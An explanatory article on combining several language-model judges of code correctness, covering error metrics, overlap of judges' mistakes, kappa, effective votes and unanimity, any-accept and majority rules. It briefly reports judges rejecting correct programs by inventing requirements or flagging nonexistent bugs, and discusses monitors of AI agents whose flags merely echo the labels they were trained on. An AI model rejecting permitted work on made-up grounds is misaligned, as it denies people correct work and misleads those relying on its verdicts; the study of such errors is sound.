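# Combining several language-model judges: when their verdicts differ and whether combining them improves accuracy

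## What a judge decides and how it can be wrong

A language-model judge is a large language model that reads a piece of work along with its requirements and either accepts or rejects it. Much of the research on such judges concerns code, because models now write programs faster than people can review them, and complete tests often do not exist. Judges make mistakes, and different judges make partly different ones. Combining the verdicts of several judges may therefore be more accurate than using one good judge, but this has to be tested by experiment.

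A short program is meant to find the maximum product of any sublist (a run of neighbouring elements) in a list of integers. One line is wrongly indented, so the program updates its record of the best product only once, after the loop ends. On the list 2, 3, 0, the right answer is 6, but every sublist that ends at the last element has the product 0, so the program never records the 6.

Bouras, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *HoarePrompt*, gave this program to several judges and collected 60 responses from each, using six wordings of the prompt. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, never found the bug. Llama 3.1-70B, a larger one, found it in 30 responses, and in all 60 when the program came with comments describing the possible values of its variables. So the three judges disagree, and Llama's verdicts without the comments also vary from one response to the next. A judge is therefore a model together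 with a checking method, and changing either one changes the errors.

*From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reviews 42 studies of language-model judges in software engineering and defines "judge" more broadly. Under its definition, a judge may take one item, a pair or a list, along with criteria such as correctness or readability and possibly a reference solution. It may return a score, a ranking or a best choice, with or without an explanation and suggestions. The accept-or-reject judge is the narrowest case because it applies one criterion to one item and has only two possible answers.

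### Four ways to check a program

Bouras and colleagues compared four checking methods on 645 solutions to programming-contest problems, half of them incorrect. In the simplest method, direct answer, the prompt contains the problem and the program, and the model replies True or False. The written-reasoning method uses nearly the same prompt, but the model must explain its reasoning step by step before giving a verdict.

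With generated tests, the model reads the specification and writes inputs along with the outputs that a correct program should give. A computer then runs the program on those inputs, and the judge accepts only if every output matches. This can fail because the model has to work out the expected outputs itself. One contest problem asks for any y smaller than x that makes gcd(x, y) + y as large as possible, where gcd is the greatest common divisor. For x = 10, the model wrote 5 as the expected output. The judge rejected a correct program that returned 9, which is equally good because both sums are 10. The models wrote 13 to 28 tests per program on average, and one mismatch is enough for a rejection. This judge accepted only 6.7% of the correct programs.

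State annotation is the most laborious method. The model goes through the program piece by piece and writes down in plain English what is true of the variables after each piece. For a loop, it describes the first three iterations separately and generalises from them. The descriptions go into the program as comments, and the model then judges the commented program.

Annotation caught a bug in the maximum-product program, and it can also lead a judge to accept a correct program that other judges reject. One correct contest solution uses an array that holds, for each position, the smaller of two costs. The direct judge got the purpose of that minimum wrong and rejected the program. The test judge also rejected it, because the model had predicted the wrong output. The annotations stated what the array held, and the annotation judge accepted the program. But the annotation judge also accepts many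 incorrect programs. With Llama 3.1-70B, it accepted 89.5% of the correct programs and 69.2% of the incorrect ones.

### Counting right and wrong verdicts

A pair of percentages like that last one says more than any single figure, as some counts from Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, make clear. Their judges looked for safety violations in the responses of language models, not for bugs, but the arithmetic is the same if one reads "violation" as "incorrect program". Of 1,000 items, 917 were correct and 83 incorrect. Judge A gave these verdicts:

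| | Accept | Reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct items | 784 | 133 | 917 |
| Incorrect items | 20 | 63 | 83 |

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right, (784 + 63) / 1,000 = 0.847. The true accept rate is the share of correct items that the judge accepts, 784 / 917 = 0.855. Some studies report the false rejection rate, which is one minus the true accept rate. The false accept rate is the share of incorrect items that the judge accepts, 20 / 83 = 0.241. Precision is the share of accepted items that are correct, 784 / 804 = 0.975.

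Two further measures combine both kinds of error. Youden's J is the true accept rate minus the false accept rate, here 0.614. It equals one for a perfect judge and zero for any judge that accepts correct and incorrect items equally often. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the correlation between verdict and truth when both take the values 0 and 1:

MCC = (784 × 63 − 20 × 133) / √(804 × 196 × 917 × 83) = 0.427

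The numerator is the product of the two right counts minus the product of the two wrong ones, and under the root stand the column and row totals of the table. Here is judge A beside a judge B from the same test, and beside a rule that accepts everything unread:

| | Judge A | Judge B | Accept everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.847 | 0.895 | 0.917 |
| True accept rate | 0.855 | 0.925 | 1 |
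| False accept rate | 0.241 | 0.434 | 1 |
| Precision | 0.975 | 0.959 | 0.917 |
| Youden's J | 0.614 | 0.491 | 0 |
| MCC | 0.427 | 0.423 | undefined |

The rule that accepts every item without checking it has the highest accuracy. Judge B comes second, although it accepts 36 of the 83 incorrect items and judge A accepts only 20. This happens because accuracy weights each class by its size, so with 917 correct items and 83 incorrect ones, performance on the correct items counts about eleven times as much. If half the items were incorrect and both judges kept the same accept rates within each class, accuracy would be 0.807 for A and 0.746 for B, and A's precision would fall from 0.975 to 0.780. MCC also depends on the class mix. It is nearly the same for the two judges in the table, but at an even split it would be 0.617 for A and 0.526 for B. J would not change, because each of its two rates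 is calculated from one class only.

J is also the factor by which a judge shrinks the true difference between two code generators' shares of correct programs. If that difference is 10 percentage points, the shares that judge A accepts will differ by 6.1 points and the shares that judge B accepts by 4.9. In 100,000 simulated choices among three judges, Collot and colleagues found the judge that ranked the models best 75.2% of the time when they chose by balanced accuracy and 67.5% of the time when they chose by plain accuracy. Balanced accuracy is (J + 1) / 2, so it ranks judges exactly as J does.

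But J treats the two errors as equally bad, and they seldom are. A team that must not ship a bug may reasonably prefer a judge with a lower J if its false accept rate is also lower. A study should therefore report both error rates as well as J, and say which verdict it counts as "positive". Collot and colleagues count a violation as positive, which makes judge A's precision 0.32 (63 of its 196 rejections were right) instead of the 0.975 in the table above. J and MCC are the same under either convention.

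### How often current judges err, and in which direction

Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) tested eight older models in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*. The best, GPT-4-turbo, accepted 72% of the correct Java functions and 50% of the wrong ones, a J of 0.22. Its J on Python was 0.11. Farrag (2026) tested six current models on short Python and Java programs in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*. When answering directly, they rejected 10.6% of the correct programs and accepted 1.0% of the buggy ones, a J of about 0.88. The two studies used different programs, so better models don't account for all of the difference in J.

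Most of the remaining errors are rejections of correct code. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026), the study that Farrag replicated, sorts the reasons models give for these rejections. Some models add a requirement that is not in the specification, or treat efficiency as compulsory when nobody asked for it. Others flag rounding problems without cause, or report an off-by-one error at a boundary where the code is right.

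Some of these rejections were justified. Farrag examined 135 supposedly correct programs that at least one model had rejected when the prompt also asked for an explanation and a fix. Of these, 38 were already known to be defective, and Farrag found defects in another 39. In 29 of those 39 cases, a model that rejected the program had named the actual defect. With corrected labels, the false rejection rate for direct answers fell from 10.6% to 3.7%. Measured error includes every disagreement between a judge and a label, so for good judges a fair part of it can come from wrong labels.

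### Classifying, choosing and listing defects

Studies of judges mix three tasks. In classification, the judge decides whether one item is acceptable. In selection, it picks the best of several candidates. In defect finding, it lists what is wrong with an item. Results from one task should not be applied to another without comment, though they often are.

Selection is easier than classification in one respect, because the judge only has to put the candidates for the same problem in the right order. For example, a judge might score the correct program 0.4 and the wrong one 0.2 on a hard problem, then score the correct program 0.9 and the wrong one 0.7 on an easy problem. It selects the correct program both times. But no single threshold separates the correct programs from the wrong ones, because the wrong program on the easy problem scores higher than the correct one on the hard problem.

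*SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) compares two models that score a coding agent's attempts. The two were nearly equal at picking the best attempt, with gains of 4.7% and 4.5%, but differed greatly in how well they told good attempts from bad. Their AUC, the chance that a random successful attempt outscores a random failed one, differed by 0.095. One was also three times better calibrated, meaning that its scores were closer to the actual frequency of success. When the researchers used the scores as rewards for further training, one model led to steady improvement and the training run with the other collapsed.

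The format of the question also affects a judge's accuracy. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gave judges pairs of programs, one correct and one incorrect. When a judge scored each program separately from 1 to 5, about half the pairs ended in a tie. Direct comparison did much better, but changing the order of the two programs shifted accuracy by up to 14%, an error that cannot arise when a judge sees only one program at a time.

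Neither accuracy nor J can describe a list of reported defects, because there is no natural count of the absent defects that the reviewer rightly left out. *SWR-Bench* (2025) contains 500 code changes with known problems and 500 clean ones, and it scores a review by matching each reported issue to the known problems. Recall is the share of known problems that the review finds, and precision is the share of reported issues that match a known problem. With a simple prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached a recall of 21.3% and a precision of 8.0%.

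A review agent can also write mostly useful comments while missing most defects. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested review agents on 174 real code changes, each with one known defect. The best agents found about a third of the defects. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial agent, found 8.1%, although 78.0% of its comments were useful. A classifier gets full credit for rejecting a buggy program even if its reason is nonsense. That seems to be rare in Farrag's short programs. When models correctly rejected a buggy program and explained why, other models judged that 99.5% of the explanations located the planted defect. That result evidently doesn't carry over to whole code changes in large projects.

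A panel's gain in one task is therefore weak evidence of a gain in the others. Several reviewers who pool their lists may well find more defects, but their combined accept-or-reject verdicts may be no better.

### What a panel has to beat

A panel uses more tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) than one judge, sometimes far more. For the 645 contest solutions, Qwen2.5-72B used 2.6 million tokens for direct answers, 3.2 million for written reasoning, 5.6 million for generated tests and 196 million for state annotation. Adding the other three methods to state annotation would increase token use by about 6%, but running all four would take eighty times as many tokens as direct answers alone.

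Studies sometimes compare a panel with the average of its members, which is too easy a comparison because anyone can use a better-than-average member alone. Among Farrag's six models, the share of correct programs wrongly rejected with direct answers ranged from 1.9% for GLM 5.3 Flash to 24.8% for GPT-6 Luna, with an average of 10.6%. If a panel of all six wrongly rejected 5%, its rate would be less than half the average, but it would still reject more than twice as many correct programs as GLM 5.3 Flash alone and require six times as many calls. Unless the panel accepted few enough buggy programs to make up for this, it would be more sensible to use GLM 5.3 Flash alone.

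A panel should therefore be compared with the best single judge. Which judge is best depends on the measure, as judges A and B showed, so the measure has to be chosen first. The judge must then be chosen using different data from the final comparison. With six judges and a few hundred programs, the top score is partly due to luck, and if the same programs were used for both steps, the panel would be compared with a judge that no one could have picked in advance.

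## Measuring how far the judges' mistakes overlap

A second judge can help only on programs where the best judge is wrong and the second one is right. Counting those programs requires running both judges on the same labelled programs, because their accuracy figures alone don't show how many there are.

Take an invented example with 200 programs and two new judges, again called A and B. Judge A gives the right verdict on 150 programs, judge B on 140, and both are right on 110. The other counts follow by subtraction:

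| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 110 | 40 | 150 |
| A wrong | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Total | 140 | 60 | 200 |

The intersection of correct verdicts is the set of programs that both judges classify correctly, here 110 of 200, or 55%. The oracle ceiling is the share that at least one judge classifies correctly, (110 + 40 + 30) / 200 = 90%. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, writes the ceiling as one minus the share of items on which every member fails, an equivalent form that works for any number of judges. A combining rule could exceed the ceiling only by overturning unanimous verdicts.

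*Quantifying Diversity of Thought* (Ali, 2026) calls the 30 programs that A gets wrong and B gets right the rescue set, and the 40 that A gets right and B gets wrong the damage set. The difference in size between these sets always equals the difference between the judges' numbers of correct verdicts, here 150 − 140 = 10. Adding a weaker judge therefore always creates more chances to overturn a right verdict than to correct a wrong one, however different its errors are.

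### Why the ceiling is not a rule

To reach 90%, a rule would have to follow A on the 40 programs in the damage set and B on the 30 in the rescue set. Telling these sets apart requires knowing which verdict is right, and with that knowledge no judge would be needed. The intersection has the same problem. No rule can use the verdicts to pick out only the 110 programs on which both judges are right, because the judges also agree on 20 programs where both are wrong.

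Without labels, one can still see whether the judges agree. Because there are only two possible verdicts, two judges that are both wrong give the same verdict. A and B therefore agree on 110 + 20 = 130 programs, and they are right on 110 of those, or 85%. On the other 70, exactly one of them is right. Always siding with A on these adds 40 right verdicts, for a total of 150, the same as using A alone. Always siding with B gives 140, and tossing a coin gives 145 on average.

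Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, measured how far real votes fall short of the ceiling. The models answered questions instead of judging programs, but the arithmetic of the vote is the same. In every possible group of three models, the strongest member got some questions wrong that another member got right. Yet a majority vote beat the strongest member in only 404 of 4,060 groups on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, and in 7 of 1,140 on MuSiQue, where the models had to combine facts from several documents.

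To do better than A, a rule needs further information, such as which judge accepted. Suppose that 100 of the 200 programs are correct and 100 incorrect. The four counts above are compatible with quite different verdicts. Here are two possible pairs of judges, one lenient and one balanced:

| | Lenient pair: correct programs | Lenient pair: incorrect programs | Balanced pair: correct programs | Balanced pair: incorrect programs |
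|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 81 | 19 | 55 | 10 |
| Only A accepts | 9 | 21 | 20 | 15 |
| Only B accepts | 9 | 31 | 15 | 20 |
| Both reject | 1 | 29 | 10 | 55 |

In both pairs, A is right on 150 of the 200 programs, B on 140 and both on 110. The lenient judges accept too much, so when they disagree, the one that rejected is usually right. If only A accepts, B is right in 21 of 30 cases, and if only B accepts, A is right in 31 of 40. Following whichever judge rejected therefore gives the right verdict on 52 of the 70 disputed programs. That makes 162 right verdicts in all, or 81%, compared with 75% for A alone.

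The balanced pair offers no such gain. When the two judges disagree, A is right in 20 of 35 cases whichever judge accepted, so always siding with A is the best use of the two verdicts. The first table is the same for both pairs because it counts only right and wrong verdicts. Finding out which kind of pair one has requires labels for only a sample of past programs, and the rule then works on new programs without labels.

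### Shared errors and the chance baseline

Judges A and B both err on 20 of the 200 programs. A errs on 25% of the programs and B on 30%, so if their errors were independent, both would err on 0.25 × 0.30 = 7.5% of the programs, or 15. The judges therefore share five more errors than we would expect by chance.

With 200 programs, chance alone would occasionally produce five more shared errors than expected. To check this, one can shuffle B's errors at random across the programs many times and count the overlap with A's errors each time. About 6% of such shuffles would give 20 or more shared errors.

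The Jaccard index divides the shared errors by all the programs on which at least one judge errs:

Jaccard = 20 / (40 + 30 + 20) = 0.22

The phi coefficient is the ordinary correlation between two columns of zeros and ones, here "A is wrong" and "B is wrong". The calculation is the same as for MCC in the previous section, with a second judge in place of the true labels:

phi = (110 × 20 − 40 × 30) / √(150 × 50 × 140 × 60) = 0.13

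Phi is zero when the judges share exactly as many errors as chance predicts, and negative when they share fewer. It can only reach one if both judges have the same accuracy, because otherwise the weaker judge must make some errors alone. For A and B the maximum is 0.88, reached if all 50 of A's errors are among B's 60. Ali therefore divides phi by its maximum, which gives 0.14 for A and B. The adjustment matters more when the judges' accuracies are further apart. Ali tested pairs drawn from ten open models on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, and measured how much a weighted vote improved on the better model in each pair. Adjusted phi explained 67% of the variation in that improvement, compared with at most 9% for raw phi.

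Counts of disagreement are a poor substitute for these measures. As Kim points out, the average error rate of two judges always equals the share of items they both get wrong plus half the share on which they disagree. For A and B, 27.5% = 10% + 17.5%. A pair of weak judges therefore has more room to disagree than a pair of strong ones. Across Kim's groups of three models, the share of items that at least one model in a pair got wrong, averaged over the pairs, had a rank correlation of 0.97 to 0.99 with the average error rate. Choosing a panel for that kind of "diversity" would mostly mean choosing weak members.

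### Why a low Jaccard index can mislead

The Jaccard index of 0.22 for A and B is higher than the 0.16 expected if they erred independently, although it looks small on a scale from zero to one. For two judges that err independently at rates p and q, the expected index is pq / (p + q − pq). *Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods for biological presence-absence data* proves this formula for species that occur at the same sites.

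This baseline falls as errors become rarer. Suppose two more accurate judges each err on 10 of the 200 programs and share 3 of those errors. Their Jaccard index is 3 / 17 = 0.18, lower than that of A and B. But they share six times as many errors as independent judges would, who would share only 0.5 on average. Their phi is 0.26, twice that of A and B, so their errors are more strongly related despite the lower Jaccard index.

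The baseline is higher when events are frequent. *A better index for analysis of co-occurrence and similarity*, also about species, gives the example of two species that occur at 67 and 65 of 100 sites. If their occurrences are unrelated, the Jaccard index will be close to one half. Interpreting a Jaccard index therefore requires the two error rates, including for the values of 0.14 to 0.36 that Saldivar and Slivinski (2026) report in *Theoria* for three ways of checking proofs.

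### Comparing with chance in each class

The baseline of 15 shared errors assumes that each judge is equally likely to err on any of the 200 programs, so judges can exceed it for reasons that have little to do with missing the same bugs. Judges that tend to accept programs will make most of their errors on the incorrect ones. They will therefore share more errors than the baseline predicts, even if each judge's errors are spread at random among the incorrect programs.

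In the lenient pair, A and B each err on 10 of the 100 correct programs, so we would expect one shared error by chance, and there is one. Among the 100 incorrect programs, A errs on 40 and B on 50, so we would expect 20 shared errors, and there are 19. The five surplus shared errors in the overall count therefore come entirely from both judges' leniency.

The judges in the balanced pair, by contrast, do tend to fail on the same programs. In each class, A errs on 25 programs and B on 30. If their errors were independent, they would share 7.5 on average, but they share 10. Phi is 0.13 within each class, the same as overall.

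| | Shared errors | Expected by chance | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either pair, all programs | 20 | 15 | 0.13 |
| Lenient pair, correct programs | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Lenient pair, incorrect programs | 19 | 20 | −0.04 |
| Balanced pair, correct programs | 10 | 7.5 | 0.13 |
| Balanced pair, incorrect programs | 10 | 7.5 | 0.13 |

A stricter rule can correct for shared leniency, as the 81% above shows. It helps much less when two judges miss the same bugs, because both accept those programs and there is no disagreement to reveal the mistake.

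Medical statisticians have long handled pairs of diagnostic tests this way. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) describes how the formulas for the accuracy of two combined tests include phi, calculated separately among people with and without the disease. *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, which deals with tests for animal diseases, measures the dependence within one class as the share of cases that both tests get right minus the product of the shares that each test gets right. For the lenient pair, this difference is 0.81 − 0.90 × 0.90 = 0 among correct programs and 0.29 − 0.60 × 0.50 = −0.01 among incorrect ones.

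Splitting by class also leaves about half the data for each estimate, or less if the class is rare. The safety test in the previous section had 83 incorrect items, and a good judge may make so few errors on a class of that size that the number it shares with another judge is mostly due to chance.

### Agreement and kappa

Many studies report how often judges agree, since measuring agreement needs no labels. Raw agreement is hard to interpret because accurate judges agree often even when their errors are unrelated. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of vision models, calculates that two observers that are each right 95% of the time and err independently agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of the items.

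Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is one when the judges always agree and zero when they agree as often as chance predicts. Chance agreement depends on what one compares, which is usually the verdicts. For verdicts, it is calculated from how often each judge accepts. The lenient A accepts 65% of the programs and the lenient B 70%, so by chance they would agree on 0.65 × 0.70 + 0.35 × 0.30 = 56%. They actually agree on 65%, which gives a kappa of 0.20. The balanced judges each accept half the programs, so by chance they would agree on 50%, and the same 65% agreement gives a kappa of 0.30.

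One can also compute kappa on whether each judge is right, though this requires labels. The two accuracies then give a chance agreement of 0.75 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.30 = 60%, and kappa is 0.125 for either pair. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) uses this version, known as error consistency, as the starting point for its own measure of how similar two models' mistakes are. Error consistency gives nearly the same information as phi, since both are the covariance of the two judges' correctness, rescaled differently.

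A high kappa between two judges' verdicts does not show that the verdicts are right. Suppose two judges accept every program with tidy comments and reject all others. They agree on every program, so their kappa is one, but if tidiness is unrelated to correctness, they are wrong about half the time. Judges can also agree because one has learned from the other. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (Huang, 2026) compares automatic checks on 456 recorded runs of a customer-service agent. A trained monitor and the benchmark's own pass-or-fail check both flagged 161 runs, compared with 93 expected by chance. The monitor was trained on that check's labels, so its flags were not independent confirmation. The monitor and a separate rule checker, which had no such link, both flagged 131 runs, compared with 136 expected by chance.

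Percentage agreement and kappa can also give quite different impressions of the same judges. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), where models judged how well AI agents used software tools, the pair that agreed most gave the same verdict 89.4% of the time, with a kappa of 0.606. The pair that agreed least gave the same verdict 70.4% of the time, but its kappa was only 0.225.

Kappa also falls when one verdict dominates. If two judges each reject 10 of 200 programs, and 5 of those rejections are shared, they agree on 95% of the programs, but chance alone would give 90.5%, so kappa is only 0.47. Feinstein and Cicchetti described this effect in 1990. *AdversaBench* (2026) warns of it because its judges assessed the answers of a weak model that failed most of the time.

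Unlike kappa between two judges, kappa between a judge and reference labels reflects the judge's accuracy. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared 21 judges with the reference labels of MT-Bench, a benchmark of chatbot answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, 0.511, and matched 84.9% of the labels. A study that reports "agreement" should therefore specify whether it is with another judge or with the labels.

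### Effective votes

Nine judges form 36 pairs, and a table of 36 correlations is hard to take in. Effective votes reduce it to one number, the number of independent judges that would carry as much information as the correlated panel. For k judges it is

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × mean phi)

where mean phi is the average over all pairs. The formula comes from the variance of an average. If k quantities have the same variance v and every pair has the correlation phi, their average has the variance v × (1 + (k − 1) × phi) / k. The average of n independent quantities has the variance v / n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the formula. It calls for phi and not kappa because phi is the ordinary correlation that appears in the variance.

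For A and B, the formula gives 2 / 1.13 = 1.8 effective votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports a mean phi of 0.391 among nine judges that assessed how pairs of sentences relate, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. More judges with the same mean phi would add little, since the formula never exceeds 1 / 0.391 = 2.6. The problem of mixed classes also affects the number of effective votes. The lenient pair has at least two within each class, but 1.8 when the classes are pooled.

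The formula averages each judge's error on a program, so it describes how much the share of mistaken judges varies from program to program. But a majority vote depends on whether that share exceeds one half, and two panels with the same number of effective votes can differ widely in how often it does.

Suppose three judges each err on 30 of 100 programs, and each pair shares 10 errors. Mean phi is 0.05 and the panel has 2.7 effective votes, whether or not the pairs share the same errors. If all three pairs share the same 10 errors, the majority is wrong only on those 10 programs, and its accuracy is 90%. If each pair shares a different 10, the majority is wrong on 30 programs, and its accuracy is 70%, no better than one judge. The oracle ceiling, the share of programs that at least one judge gets right, is 90% in the first case and 100% in the second, where the three judges never all err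 on the same program.

Kim gives the identity behind this example. The accuracy of a majority of three judges is 1 − 3D + 2F, where D is the share of items that both judges in a pair get wrong, averaged over the three pairs, and F is the share that all three get wrong. Chen proves that pairwise figures cannot determine the share that every judge gets wrong on panels of three or more, so one has to count it directly. Estimates based on pairwise figures can be far too low. When Chen gave 330 competition mathematics problems to 67 models, all 67 failed on 5.2% of the problems, about two and a half times the share predicted by a standard statistical model fitted to the average pairwise correlation.

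Effective votes also don't account for how accurate the judges are, or how much better the best one is than the rest. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check labels for online shop products. Their errors had a mean correlation of 0.36, which gives about 2.6 effective votes, and the panel was more accurate than any of its members. Kohli's nine judges had nearly as many effective votes, 2.2, but their majority vote was no more than negligibly better than the best single judge.

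## Choosing between unanimity, any acceptance and majority

Combining several judges' verdicts into one requires a rule. The unanimous rule accepts an item only if every judge accepts it, which is how some committees of models check database queries. The any-accept rule accepts an item if at least one judge does, and the majority rule if more than half do. Each rule accepts an item if at least k of the n judges accept it, where k is n for unanimity, 1 for any acceptance, and the smallest whole number above n / 2 for a majority. With two judges, "more than half" means both, so the majority rule differs from the unanimous rule only when there are at least three judges.

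Raising k, the number of judges that must accept an item, can turn acceptances into rejections but never the reverse. A stricter rule therefore tends to lower both the false accept rate and the true accept rate. It is worth using only if it rejects enough more incorrect items to make up for the extra correct ones it rejects.

### Vetoes and second chances

Under the unanimous rule with two judges, judge 2 can veto any item that judge 1 accepts. Compared with using judge 1 alone, this changes the outcome only for items that judge 1 accepts and judge 2 rejects. Accuracy therefore rises only if more of those items are incorrect than correct.

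Let π be the share of all items that are correct, c₁ the share of correct items that only judge 1 accepts, and w₁ the share of incorrect items that only judge 1 accepts. The veto raises accuracy if

(1 − π) × w₁ > π × c₁

If the two errors differ in cost, let L be the cost of accepting an incorrect item divided by the cost of rejecting a correct one. The veto lowers the total cost if

L × (1 − π) × w₁ > π × c₁

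Under the any-accept rule, judge 2 instead gives a second chance to the items that judge 1 rejected. With c₂ and w₂ for the shares of correct and incorrect items that only judge 2 accepts, the second chance lowers the total cost if

π × c₂ > L × (1 − π) × w₂

These conditions compare each rule with judge 1. Swapping the subscripts gives the conditions for judge 2. A rule is worth using only if it beats both judges.

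Suppose judge 1 accepts 90% of the correct items and 30% of the incorrect ones, judge 2 accepts 80% and 20%, and their errors are independent within each class. Judge 1 then accepts, and judge 2 rejects, 0.90 × 0.20 = 18% of the correct items and 0.30 × 0.80 = 24% of the incorrect ones. The reverse happens for 0.10 × 0.80 = 8% and 0.70 × 0.20 = 14%.

| | True accept rate | False accept rate | Accuracy if 50% are correct | Accuracy if 90% are correct |
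|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 90% | 30% | 80% | 88% |
| Judge 2 | 80% | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| Unanimous rule | 72% | 6% | 83% | 74% |
| Any-accept rule | 98% | 44% | 77% | 94% |

With 100 correct and 100 incorrect items, requiring judge 2 to accept as well removes 24 incorrect items but also 18 correct ones. With 900 correct and 100 incorrect items, it still removes 24 incorrect items but loses 162 correct ones. Also accepting the items that only judge 2 accepts would instead recover 72 correct items and let in 14 incorrect ones. At that mix, the any-accept rule is also the only one of the four options more accurate than accepting everything unread, which scores 90%.

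Youden's J is 0.66 for unanimity, 0.54 for any acceptance and 0.60 for each judge alone, regardless of the share of items that are correct. Choosing the rule with the highest J therefore always favors unanimity, which is the right choice when half the items are correct but the wrong one when 90% are.

With two judges, the accuracies of unanimity and any acceptance add up to the sum of the judges' own accuracies. Here 83 + 77 = 80 + 80, and 74 + 94 = 88 + 80. Both rules accept an item if both judges do, only any acceptance accepts it if one judge does, and neither rule accepts it if neither judge does. The two rules therefore give as many right verdicts on each item as the two judges. If one rule is more accurate than the judges' average, the other is less accurate by the same amount, so a team that picks the wrong rule would do better with its more accurate judge alone.

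### Base rates and costs

If wrong acceptances and wrong rejections count equally, letting judge 2 veto judge 1's acceptances improves on judge 1 alone when fewer than 57% of the items are correct. At that share, π / (1 − π) equals 0.24 / 0.18. Letting judge 2 accept items that judge 1 rejected improves on judge 1 alone when more than 64% are correct. Between 57% and 64%, judge 1 alone is more accurate than either rule.

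These limits shift when one kind of error is worse than the other. If accepting an incorrect program is ten times as bad as rejecting a correct one, unanimity has the lowest weighted error in the example with 900 correct and 100 incorrect programs, although it is the least accurate of the four options. It rejects 252 correct programs and accepts 6 incorrect ones, for a weighted error of 252 + 10 × 6 = 312. The weighted error is 380 for judge 2 alone, 390 for judge 1 alone, and 458 for the any-accept rule.

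A team seldom knows L exactly, but it may not need to. At this mix, unanimity leads to the least harm once L exceeds 6.75. Any acceptance leads to the least harm when L is below about 5, unless L is so small that accepting everything leads to even less. A team that is sure a shipped bug does at least ten times the harm of a needless rejection can therefore choose unanimity without an exact figure.

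### Shared errors can reverse the choice

Independence between the judges matters as much as the mix of correct and incorrect items. If the share of incorrect items that both judges accept rises from 6% to 18%, while each judge's own accept rates and the results on correct items stay the same, phi among the incorrect items is 0.65. Judge 2's veto then removes only 30 − 18 = 12% of the incorrect items and still loses 18% of the correct ones. If half the items are correct, the accuracy of unanimity falls from 83% to 77%, below that of either judge alone. With the same even split, the veto breaks even when both judges accept 12% of the incorrect items, twice the share expected by chance.

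The any-accept rule's accuracy rises from 77% to 83%, a gain equal to unanimity's loss. Judge 2 wrongly accepts 20% of the incorrect items, but judge 1 has already accepted most of these (18% of the incorrect items), so judge 2 now adds only 20 − 18 = 2%. It still recovers 8% of the correct items after judge 1 rejects them.

Two judges that share false accepts can therefore still be useful together, but requiring unanimity, the usual remedy for false accepts, can be the wrong rule for them. The pair becomes useless if the judges also share enough false rejections. Suppose they both reject 8% of the correct items instead of 2%. Only judge 1 then accepts 12% of the correct items and 12% of the incorrect ones, and only judge 2 accepts 2% of each. Because these shares are equal, a disputed item is as likely to be correct as incorrect, whichever judge accepted it, and unanimity and any acceptance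 both score 80%.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic argument for majority voting is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes an odd number of judges that are all right with the same probability p, where p is greater than one half. It also assumes that the judges are right or wrong independently of one another. The probability that the majority is right then increases with the number of judges and approaches one. For three judges it is

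p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

which is 78% when p is 70%. Five such judges reach 84% and nine reach 90%.

Judges may not be independent even if they cannot see one another's verdicts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that votes can be correlated through common causes, such as evidence that every voter has seen. Language-model judges that check the same program read the same specification, and an ambiguous sentence in it can mislead all of them.

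One can restore independence by considering only items that are alike in whatever affects all the judges. But on some kinds of item, each judge will be wrong more often than right, and a majority will be less accurate than a single judge. For example, suppose each judge is right with probability 90% on four fifths of the programs and 30% on the rest, independently within each group. One judge is right 78% of the time, a majority of three 82.1% and a majority of five 82.6%. Accuracy then falls to 81.9% with nine judges and approaches 80% as the panel grows, because a single judge is more likely right than wrong on only 80% of the programs.

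Without assuming independence, the majority vote of three judges who are each 70% accurate can be anywhere from 55% to 100% accurate. On 100 items, the judges make 90 errors in total. The majority is wrong only when at least two judges err on the same item, so 90 errors can make it wrong on at most 45 items. If the 90 errors fall on 90 different items, the majority is always right. For larger panels, *How many classifiers do we need?* (2024) gives a general limit on the error rate of a majority vote, which is twice the average error rate of its members.

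In *Is Independence Good For Combining Classifiers?*, Kuncheva, Whitaker and colleagues examined all 36,151 ways in which the errors of three classifiers, each 60% accurate, can overlap on 100 items. The majority vote was more accurate than it would be with independent errors in 41% of these cases, and less accurate than a single classifier in 31%. These percentages don't measure how often each case occurs in practice. The best cases require errors to coincide less often than chance would predict, and in *A theoretical analysis of the limits of majority voting errors*, Ruta and Gabrys (2002) consider such negative correlation very unlikely in real classification problems.

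### Why a majority of lenient judges fails

Overall accuracy above one half is also not enough if it comes from high accuracy on only one class. *When is the majority-vote classifier beneficial?* (Zhu, 2013) shows that with equal shares of both classes, a large panel improves on its typical member only if the average true accept rate is at least 50% and the average false accept rate is at most 50%. This result excludes judges that do worse than chance and requires limited correlation between judges. If both rates are above 50%, a large enough panel will accept everything, because most judges accept most items of either class.

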